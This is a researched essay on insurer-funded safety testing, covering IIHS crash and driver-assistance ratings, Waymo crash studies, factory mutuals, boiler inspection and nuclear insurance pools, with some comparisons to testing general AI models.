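IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, with the barrier covering a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side and a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), engineers consider how far the structure has pushed into the space around the driver, what forces the dummy's instruments recorded, and how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.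 They combine these into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS rates some cars without crashing them, either by checking test data from the manufacturer or by giving the same rating to models that share a structure.

About 10 per cent of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40 per cent were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. The most common change was to strengthen the passenger compartment, sometimes by adding a few millimetres of metal. No law required these changes, but car buyers consult the ratings, and manufacturers want the awards that IIHS gives to the best performers.

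But manufacturers were responding to a test that covered only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and its door opened. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. Both the RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly stronger structures on the driver's side, but some cars that looked the same on both sides also did worse on the passenger's side.

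IIHS had expected something like this. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said that it had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them change more vehicles quickly. The engineers also repeated the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of two models and found little difference between the two sides. Becky Mueller, who led the study, said that other organisations run that test on the opposite side for countries that drive on the left, so cars for the world market need to be strong on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no such incentive to strengthen the passenger's side against it. In 2017 IIHS began to rate the passenger's side, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both.

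Once nearly every car passes a test, it no longer helps buyers compare cars, so IIHS has to replace it with a harder one. IIHS updated its side test in 2021, using a heavier barrier and a higher speed, and a year later it added a dummy in the back seat to its original frontal test. It dropped its roof test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle passed and federal standards had become similar. IIHS also tests driver assistance systems and how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

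The institute has no power to ban or recall a car. David Harkey, its president, told a House subcommittee that ratings can still move faster than regulation (Harkey 2025). His example was the metal guard on the back of a lorry trailer, which stops a car from sliding underneath. IIHS started an award for strong guards, and the share of new trailers that met its criteria rose from 1 per cent in 2015 to more than two-thirds. The government updated its own rule in 2022, but Harkey said it was much weaker. On the other hand, IIHS first petitioned the government in 2013 to require antilock brakes on motorcycles, and 12 years later it had received no reply.

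Kevin Frazier, a law professor, wants a similar body for AI and other new technologies. In *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that courts and politicians have left federal agencies too constrained to set ambitious standards. He says a private tester could start sooner and show buyers which products are safer. His proposed body would require companies to submit to its tests, which IIHS cannot do. He does not say who would pay for it, whereas IIHS has a steady income because its members already owe money for crashes.

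### Do the ratings save lives?

IIHS's own staff have done most of the research on whether better-rated cars protect people on real roads. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11 per cent less likely to die, so most of the benefit came before the step from acceptable to good. The 5 per cent reduction for marginal-rated vehicles could have been due to chance.

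The effect of the design changes on small overlap crashes is probably larger, because federal crash records do not identify those crashes and Teoh and Monfort had to include frontal crashes of every kind. The results for the side test are much stronger. Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* found that drivers of good-rated vehicles had a 70 per cent lower risk of death in side crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones.

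In June 2026 IIHS published an estimate for the whole programme. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, asked how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars on the road had never risen. They first compared death rates per registered vehicle, to find how much lower the rate was in good-rated cars than in all other rated cars. If *E* is that reduction, *F* the deaths in a given year, *G* the share of good-rated cars in that year and *G*₀ the share when the test began, then

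lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people die in a year, good-rated cars have a 20 per cent lower death rate, and their share has grown from 10 to 90 per cent. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.82, or about 195 lives saved. Dividing by 0.82 adjusts for the safer cars already on the road, without which there would have been more than 1,000 deaths.

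For 1999 to 2024 the total came to 48,352 lives.

| Test | First year | Lives saved | Lower death rate in good-rated cars, people wearing belts | Lower death rate, people without belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% overlap | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Front, 25% overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
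| Front, 25% overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

The estimate assumes that nothing else about good-rated cars or their drivers lowers the death rate. But people in lower-rated vehicles wore seat belts less often, so Schumacher and colleagues calculated the effect separately for people with and without belts. This lowered the total from 52,937, though part of the drop came from leaving out deaths where belt use was unknown. They did not adjust for the driver's age or sex, or for the vehicle's weight. In *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*, IIHS itself attributes much of the gap in death rates between ordinary cars and sports cars to the way people drive them.

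The small overlap results suggest that the missing adjustments matter. Schumacher and colleagues compared good-rated cars with all others, including acceptable ones, and found a death rate 20 to 25 per cent lower. Teoh and Monfort compared them only with the worst cars, which should have given a bigger difference, yet after adjustment they found 12 per cent. The methods also differ because a count per registered vehicle, unlike a count per crash, reflects how often a car crashes. The small overlap tests account for less than a tenth of the total, while the first frontal test accounts for half. The older evidence for the frontal test is less certain. A 2005 study by Charles Farmer of IIHS found that drivers of good-rated cars were 74 per cent less likely to die in head-on crashes, but the 34 per cent figure for all crashes had a margin of error that included no effect.

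It is harder to say how much manufacturers would have improved their cars without the ratings, because the federal government introduced its own ratings and tougher standards over the same period. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only cars with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year, only those that also had side airbags and stability control. They also point out that manufacturers usually improved their cars soon after IIHS introduced a test. Federal researchers were more cautious in a 2024 report on vehicle safety technology. They did not estimate how many lives any ratings programme had saved, beyond the first few years of the government's own, because they had already counted improvements made at the same time.

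The programme would be worth its cost even if the estimate of lives saved were much too high. Insurers gave the institute $600 million over the period, or about $12,400 for each life in the estimate. If the ratings saved only a tenth of those lives, the cost was about $124,000 each, far below the $13.7 million at which the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death in 2024. Schumacher and colleagues used such values to put the benefit at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the cost.

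Very little of that $538 billion went to insurers. It measures what people would pay to avoid the risk of death, whereas an insurer saves only the cost of the claim. Many states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of liability cover for each person they injure. If the tests prevented all the deaths in the estimate, insurers would have recovered their money by saving $12,400 per death. If the tests prevented only one in ten of those deaths, insurers would have needed savings on injuries as well. Crash tests do prevent injuries, and a badly hurt survivor can cost an insurer more than a death, but HLDI's *Injury, Collision, & Theft Losses* (2000) warned that serious injuries and deaths were too rare to have much influence on its injury figures. Insurers' claims are mostly for minor injuries and damaged cars, while the institute's best-known tests aim to prevent deaths.

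### The insurers' campaign for airbags

Insurers also tried to make the government require safer cars. Trout lists lobbying for stricter regulation as one way insurers can reduce losses, and airbags are the clearest American example.

In the 1970s, roughly half or more of American drivers did not wear seat belts. Safety researchers wanted "passive restraints", devices such as airbags and automatic seat belts that protect people without any action on their part. IIHS ran crash tests to show that airbags worked and presented the results to a committee of Congress. Car makers objected to the cost and feared lawsuits if an airbag failed to inflate. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered them to install either airbags or automatic belts, starting with 1982 models.

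The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, before it took effect. Its highway safety agency reasoned that manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and that owners could detach them, so the rule might save few lives. State Farm, the largest car insurer, sued, as did the National Association of Independent Insurers. The association was one of IIHS's three founders, according to doc.surf's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry.

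*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* reached the Supreme Court in 1983. The justices unanimously found that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court described the car industry's long resistance to airbags as "the regulatory equivalent of war". The Department issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring frontal airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s. Harkey testified that this requirement saved 70,000 lives through 2019, more than IIHS claims for all its crash ratings.

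This history is hard to reconcile with Avraham and Porat's view that insurers resisted passive restraints. If State Farm, a dominant insurer, had wanted to keep risk high, it would not have gone to the Supreme Court to reduce it. State Farm is also a mutual, the type of insurer that Trout favours.

*Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994), by Robert Kneuper and Bruce Yandle, attributes the campaign to the insurers' own interests. Under an airbag rule, manufacturers and car buyers pay for the equipment, while insurers pay fewer injury claims. Every new car has to comply, so no insurer bears a cost that its rivals avoid. FEE, a free-market foundation, noted that insurers spoke publicly of saving lives, but that airbags would also save them millions of dollars in claims.

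In *The Impact of Airbag Adoption on Relative Personal Injury*, Peterson and Hoffer (1994) used published data from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) to test whether airbags reduced insurance claims. Among cars of the 1989 to 1991 model years, injury and collision losses were never lower in cars with airbags than in cars with belts alone, and were usually much higher. A follow-up study with Edward Millner, which covered models up to 1993, also found higher claims. According to Reason (1996), Steven Peterson's explanation was that drivers who feel protected drive more aggressively.

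Other explanations are possible. Airbags are expensive to replace after a crash, which raises collision claims, and the first buyers of cars with airbags may have differed from other drivers. Injury claims are also a poor measure of deaths, as HLDI warned, so airbags could save many lives even as insurers' costs rose. The same *Reason* article cites an IIHS finding that airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes by 24 per cent compared with belts alone.

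The claims data suggest that insurers did not profit from airbags, at least at first. But the data do not show what insurers expected in the 1970s, when almost no cars had airbags and IIHS's crash tests were promising. Kneuper and Yandle's explanation is still plausible if it means that insurers hoped to save money. Even if that hope was mistaken, it led them to support a rule that did much more to save lives than to reduce their claims.

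The 1984 rule may also have mattered less than the insurers thought. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that manufacturers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the media how airbags had performed. If so, many cars would have had airbags without a law. But buyers could learn from others' experience only once enough cars had airbags, and the rule had pushed manufacturers to install them.

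IIHS now tells prospective members that it does not lobby, which helps make their contributions tax-deductible. But in its own history, IIHS counts itself among the safety advocates who "lobbied for decades" for airbags.

### The same model for houses

Property insurers fund a similar body, the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), which studies how buildings withstand storms, fire and other disasters. Its members sell about 76 per cent of residential and 50 per cent of commercial property insurance in the United States. IBHS says all property insurers ought to contribute, so free-riding is a larger problem there than at IIHS. It tests full-size houses in a wind chamber in South Carolina and publishes a building standard called Fortified, which calls for features such as a sealed roof deck and stronger nails.

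Researchers at the University of Alabama tested the standard against insurance claims from Hurricane Sally, which struck the state's coast in 2020. Homes that met it had less than half as many claims as ordinary homes, and the claims were smaller on average. Unlike a crash rating, this comparison directly measures what insurers save. But houses last far longer than cars, and most houses in a storm's path are already built. Home insurers must persuade owners to pay for a better roof, usually when the old one needs replacing, whereas IIHS can improve millions of cars by persuading a few manufacturers.

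## Insurers' tests of automated driving

A crash test measures how well a car protects people in a crash. Since 2013, IIHS has also rated systems designed to prevent crashes. These systems depend on software that detects cars, lanes and people in camera images and radar signals. Such software now commonly relies on machine learning, meaning it learned from examples instead of only following rules a programmer wrote. So car insurers already pay for tests of one kind of AI.

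Insurers' tests began with automatic emergency braking. Engineers drive a car towards a dummy vehicle or a mannequin and record whether it brakes in time. By June 2023 IIHS had rated 194 of that model year's systems for avoiding pedestrians in daylight, and 33 of them avoided the mannequin in every test, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Issues Public Comment to DOT* (2023). In the dark, 12 of 114 systems did. In 2016 IIHS worked with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to get 20 manufacturers to fit automatic braking to nearly all their new cars by September 2022.

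The insurers' data institute, HLDI, used claims data to compare otherwise similar cars from model years 2017 to 2022 with and without a package of crash-avoidance features. Cars with the package had nearly 40 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Each claim cost 15 per cent more on average, because automatic braking mostly prevents cheap, low-speed collisions. Overall, insurers paid about 30 per cent less (0.6 × 1.15 = 0.69), which matches the total in ConsumerAffairs' *Crash-avoidance technology can raise repair bills*.

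The pedestrian tests have a gap like the one in the first small overlap test. They cover cars going straight, but the car is turning in about 40 per cent of police-recorded pedestrian crashes. IIHS researchers told the regulator in 2023 that existing systems were not preventing those crashes.

### Ratings for partial automation

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driver with little to do tends to stop paying attention. IIHS (2022) announced that it would rate the safeguards against inattention, and expected to publish the first ratings that year. It published them in March 2024, for 14 systems from nine manufacturers.

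Engineers block the lens of the camera that watches the driver, cover the driver's face, look down, or take their hands off the wheel. For systems that allow hands-free driving, they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone. They then time the car's warnings. The table lists the main requirements and how many systems fully met each, from IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

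| Area | What the system must do | Systems that met it, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect that the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands are not ready to steer | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, and a third kind (or start slowing down) within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help, and stay off for the rest of the drive | 1 |
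| Lane changes | Change lanes only if the driver starts or confirms it | 12 |
| Restarting after a stop | Wait for the driver if the stop was long or the driver is looking away | 7 |
| Shared steering | Stay on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | Refuse to work if the driver is unbelted or if automatic braking or lane departure prevention is off | 3 |

IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The acceptable one, Lexus's Teammate, began its warnings after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. A second system offered on the same Lexus model took no emergency action, and IIHS rated it poor. Super Cruise was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, but IIHS rated it marginal because it changed lanes without the driver's input and did badly at monitoring the driver.

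Harkey, IIHS's president, said that at least one system did well in each area, so manufacturers already knew how to fix the faults, in some cases with a software update. He expected them to improve quickly, as they had after earlier crash tests. Readers cannot tell from IIHS's published ratings whether they did, because the table covers only those 14 systems, from model years 2021 to 2024, and the two Tesla entries are for software that predated a recall in December 2023. Software can change after the test without any visible change to the car, so these ratings go out of date faster than ratings of a steel frame.

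Manufacturers also have less reason to care about this rating than about a crash test, because it does not count towards IIHS's main awards. The requirements for those awards include crash tests, headlights and automatic braking, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). Tesla's Model Y won the higher award, Top Safety Pick+, in that round, although IIHS had rated both of Tesla's partial automation systems poor in 2024, when it tested them in a Model 3. IIHS does plan to require features that detect signs of impaired driving for the higher award, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

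The safeguard ratings measure neither how well the software drives nor how often cars that use it crash. IIHS has found no evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, told Motor1 that the data show no benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centering, and that drivers using them are more likely to be distracted. By contrast, automatic braking and similar systems have halved the number of cars that rear-end another. Harkey was milder in July 2026, saying that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit" but that he worried about risky behaviour, according to WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026). Until there is better evidence on crashes, the case for the ratings rests on the reasonable assumption that attentive drivers are safer.

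### Insurance claims against driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis that carry passengers without a driver. With no driver to monitor, the main question is whether the car crashes less than a person would. Waymo and Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, tried to answer it by comparing liability claims per mile.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to Waymo (2023), there were no injury claims and far fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have caused. The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, December 2024), covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Swiss Re supplied the figures for human drivers, from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

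| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The counts come from a Waymo announcement that Human Progress quotes. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between two claims and 26, even though two is a small number. With two claims observed, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as seven, which is little more than a quarter of 26.

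Insurance claims can capture minor crashes that drivers often do not report to the police, because people whose cars are damaged have a reason to claim. But liability claims reflect blame as well as danger. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and another driver hits it, the claim will often go to the other driver's insurer. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", since insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. Gode is also the study's second author, so Waymo took part in the research on its own cars, and it published the result.

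The claims study had not been updated by June 2026, when *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on setting premiums for driverless cars, still used its 25.3-million-mile figures. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million driverless miles by the end of that month, so the study covers less than a tenth of their record. Waymo's own safety figures cover all of it and, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo calculated both rates itself, and raised the human rate to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that drivers do not report.

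### A count by the insurers' own institute

In July 2026 IIHS published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison that needed Waymo's mileage but in which Waymo otherwise took no part. The researchers started from the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021, which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. They removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then removed incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736.

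The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent and counted every maybe as a yes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a statistical margin of 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to be reliable.

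Injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer, but that is partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The comparison also excludes motorways, because Waymo did not yet use them without a driver, and the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective. Still, earlier studies using other methods, including the Swiss Re one, point the same way and do not share all the same weaknesses.

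Insurers fund IIHS, yet it published this strong evidence in favour of self-driving cars, which Avraham and Porat accuse insurers of trying to delay.

### The data that insurers lack

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported, but no one outside the company knew how many miles its cars had driven. The law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by choice, while other companies release little or none. Nearly all the crash descriptions had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

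Companies may also report crashes incompletely. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later announced a settlement with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

When an ordinary car with partial automation crashes, insurers often cannot tell whether the software or the driver was in control. IIHS asked NHTSA in 2013, 2018, 2021 and 2023 to make manufacturers record the use of such systems in the car's event recorder, which stores data from the moments around a crash. In May 2024 David Kidd, an IIHS scientist, criticised the regulator's "hands-off" approach and wrote that the institute had become a "de facto regulator" through its safeguard ratings, according to F&I Magazine's *Traffic Safety Group, Senators Call for ADS Scrutiny* (2024). IIHS has no legal power to make manufacturers hand over data.

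NHTSA has met the insurers' requests only in part. In June 2025 it amended its reporting order so that companies no longer have to report the most trivial incidents, which makes the records easier to compare with police reports, but it did not require companies to report mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes Harkey saying that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

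Insurers want the data for their own business as well as for safety. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body whose members write 53 per cent of American car insurance, asks for crash data that insurers can use for underwriting and pricing. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) to a Senate committee, NAMIC supported the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would make companies report their mileage and any crash that injures someone. NAMIC wants the federal government to judge whether the cars are safe, and the states to keep control of insurance and liability. It also argues that insurers need reliable figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they can price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited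 Deployments*).

### Why cars are easier than general AI

An automated car does one job, which people have done for more than a century, so testers can compare it with human drivers. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Crashes are visible and usually happen at a known place and time, and someone nearly always seeks money for the damage. Because car insurance is compulsory in most American states, insurers have records of many of these losses, which HLDI can pool. IIHS can test a partial automation system by obtaining the car, whereas the developer of a general AI model decides who may examine it.

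None of this is true of a general AI model that writes software, gives medical advice and handles a company's accounts. Nobody has agreed on a unit of use equivalent to a mile driven, or on how often a human doing the same mix of work would cause harm. Businesses that use such a model can often go without insurance for it, so they may never report their losses to an insurer.

Even for cars, the method works much better for common harms than for rare ones. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of doing as well. According to Clubic, 271 million miles are still too few to measure Waymo's fatal crashes separately.

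## Specialist and mutual insurers of factories, boilers and nuclear plants

Serious accidents at factories and power plants, like fatal robotaxi crashes, are too rare to provide much data. An insurer might cover a mill for thirty years before it burned down, and most reactors never harm anyone outside the plant. But a single accident can cost more than the insurer has collected in many years. Insurers in these trades could not wait for claims to learn which customers were careless, so they hired engineers to inspect the sites.

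### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen, a woollen mill owner in Providence, Rhode Island, had fitted his mills with fire doors, sprinklers and other protections that were then rare in America. In 1835, during an economic depression, insurers were raising rates for all mill owners, whatever their history of fires, and Allen's insurer refused to charge him less. The story appears in *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, by Hagley, a museum and library of business history in Delaware.

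Allen and other mill owners who had taken similar precautions could not find a cheaper insurer, so they founded their own, the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. Its customers owned it, and it insured only mills that were well built and well protected against fire. One small company could not survive the loss of a whole factory. Allen therefore started a second mutual in 1848, and two years later he persuaded a group of Boston manufacturers to form a third, according to Small State Big History, a website about Rhode Island. These companies and others like them became known as the Factory Mutuals.

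The mutuals regularly sent inspectors to members' mills and studied each fire for ways to prevent others. By 1900 they covered about $1 billion of property. Atkinson (1900), president of the Boston company, wrote that he knew of no other organisation whose "prime motive" was to prevent fires, with payment for losses secondary.

Members paid lower premiums than other insurers charged and had fewer losses, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a short biography. But a company that turns away dangerous mills will have fewer fires than its rivals even if it never prevents one. The better argument for the mutuals is that owners had to improve their mills to get the cheaper cover and keep them in good order to pass later inspections. How many fires these requirements prevented depends on how many owners would have bought sprinklers anyway, as Allen had.

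The mutuals later opened laboratories to test sprinklers and other fire equipment. A series of mergers combined them into a single company, FM, which is still a mutual and insures large industrial properties. FM certifies fire protection products and publishes its engineering guidelines, so builders who have never bought a policy from it can use them. Engineers who visit customers' buildings still do most of its work, and the customers get most of the benefit.

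### Boiler inspection as the product

In the 1860s a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days. Before the Civil War, a club of young engineers and manufacturers in Hartford, Connecticut, had proposed selling boiler inspections together with a guarantee against loss. The war interrupted their plans, but in 1866 local businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to carry them out.

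The guarantee made the inspection more believable. A boiler owner cannot easily judge an inspector's competence, but an insurer loses money when its inspector passes a cracked boiler. The arrangement also weakens Avraham and Porat's objection that customers who become safe will stop buying insurance. Customers are paying in large part for the inspection, and a boiler that is safe this year will still need inspecting next year.

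About half of Hartford Steam Boiler's staff, more than 1,200 people, are engineers, inspectors and technicians. A large part of each premium must therefore pay for their time, which is unusual in insurance. The company has never been a mutual. It now belongs to the German reinsurer Munich Re, which bought it from the insurer AIG in 2009.

Rules for building boilers protect more people than the inspection of any single boiler. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote its own boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national boiler code, which insurers' engineers helped to draft. Many American states now let an insurer's licensed inspector carry out legally required boiler inspections, so the insurer enforces a public rule while checking its own risk.

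In 1919 Hartford Steam Boiler also began promoting a simple arrangement of pipes, now called the Hartford Loop, that stops a heating boiler from draining dry when a return pipe leaks. Any plumber could copy it, including those working for uninsured owners or customers of rival insurers.

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much the insurer contributed, because steel and welding improved and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines over the same years.

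### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Private insurers would not cover the first American nuclear power plants without government help. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident. Insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of liability cover, and the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more.

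Congress later shifted the government's share to the industry. Since 1975 the owners of large reactors have had to promise to contribute after a serious accident at any large reactor. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, licensed the eightieth large reactor. By then the industry's own coverage exceeded the original $560 million, and the government's promise to pay ended for large reactors, according to the NRC's 2021 report to Congress.

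NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the present amounts.

| Source of money after an accident | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy from the insurers' pool | $500 million for each site | $0.5 billion |
| Charges on the owners of all large reactors | up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Extra charge if a court expects that not to be enough | up to about $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
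| Congress | whatever it decides | no set amount |

The owners' contributions are called retrospective premiums because nobody pays them until after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes them as a form of self-insurance by the industry. Owners owe an equal share of the damage above $500 million for each reactor they own, wherever the accident happened, so the owner of a single reactor could owe about $166 million because of a mistake at someone else's plant. This gives owners a strong reason to care how other owners run their plants. But the charge is the same for careful and careless owners, so it does not reward an owner for being safer than the rest.

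The money totals just over $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times as much. The law gives neither the insurers nor the reactor owners a financial reason to prevent damage above the limit, although an owner would also lose a valuable plant.

Insurers now carry a smaller part of the risk than the table suggests. The $60 million of cover they offered for each site in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million at today's prices, which is more than they offer now. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents altogether.

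### The insurers' engineers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the $500 million policies, has no competitors. It isn't a mutual, because its members are insurance and reinsurance companies. In 2025 it charged an average of about $1.5 million per site, which is about $84 million a year for 56 sites, the number in 2020. An accident that used up one policy would therefore cost nearly six years of premiums from every reactor site in the country.

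ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, their purpose is to protect the pool's members and reinsurers and to collect the information needed to set premiums. They look at matters such as fire protection, the transport of radioactive material and emergency plans, and they recommend changes. They also evaluate new reactor designs. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, says this engineering review quietly decides whether a project goes ahead. WTW advises developers on such risks, so it has some interest in making the review sound important.

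After an inspection, ANI gives each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, and a plant with a worse factor pays a higher premium. Trout describes this as a case of an insurer that does price safety, but the amounts are small. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so a rating that doubled it would cost the owner another $1.1 million, while a large reactor produces several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year. ANI's power to refuse cover is probably a stronger incentive, since an owner must have the policy and cannot buy it from anyone else. Engineers' recommendations may also persuade managers who would ignore a small change in price.

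Insurers covered only a small part of the cost of the American nuclear power industry's worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The reactor partly melted, but there were no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a lawsuit over economic losses. They paid about $71 million over 24 years, including $29 million in expenses rather than compensation. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million.

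The NRC responded by requiring owners to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, now at least $1.06 billion per site. The only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies that run the plants. According to the insurance rating agency AM Best, NEIL has its own panel of nuclear engineers who work on preventing losses. NEIL returns surplus to its members, so they benefit when there are fewer accidents. If losses are heavy, it can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, and members have to show they could pay. NEIL has never had to do this.

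Four groups therefore inspect American reactors for safety: the government, ANI, NEIL and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to monitor itself. ANI keeps in touch with the government and the Institute to avoid repeating their work. Because so many groups inspect the same reactors, it is very hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers. From 1957 to 2018 ANI paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents. That is not much for six decades of nuclear power, but the total would also be small if the government's inspectors had done all the work.

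*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) treats the arrangement as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. That seems right, because government made the insurance compulsory, limited the liability and inspected the plants, and insurers added their own engineers.

### Does it matter who owns the insurer?

Trout, who would like a mutual for AI developers, bases his preference for mutuals partly on Henry Hansmann's 1985 article *The Organization of Insurance Companies*. A mutual returns the savings from prevention to its policyholders. Its members also usually work in the same trade and know more about each other's risks than an outside insurer would, which makes it easier to set fair prices and harder to cheat. They also put pressure on careless members, whose accidents they would have to pay for.

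All of this fits the mill owners and NEIL. But Hartford Steam Boiler and ANI also employ engineers to inspect their customers, and they are not mutuals. All four specialise in a few dangers and cover customers whose accidents are expensive enough to justify the cost of a visit. Even Abraham and Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make the world much safer, agree that specialists can be good at reducing losses. In these cases, specialising seems to matter more than ownership, though four companies are too few to settle it, and people remember these four because they succeeded.

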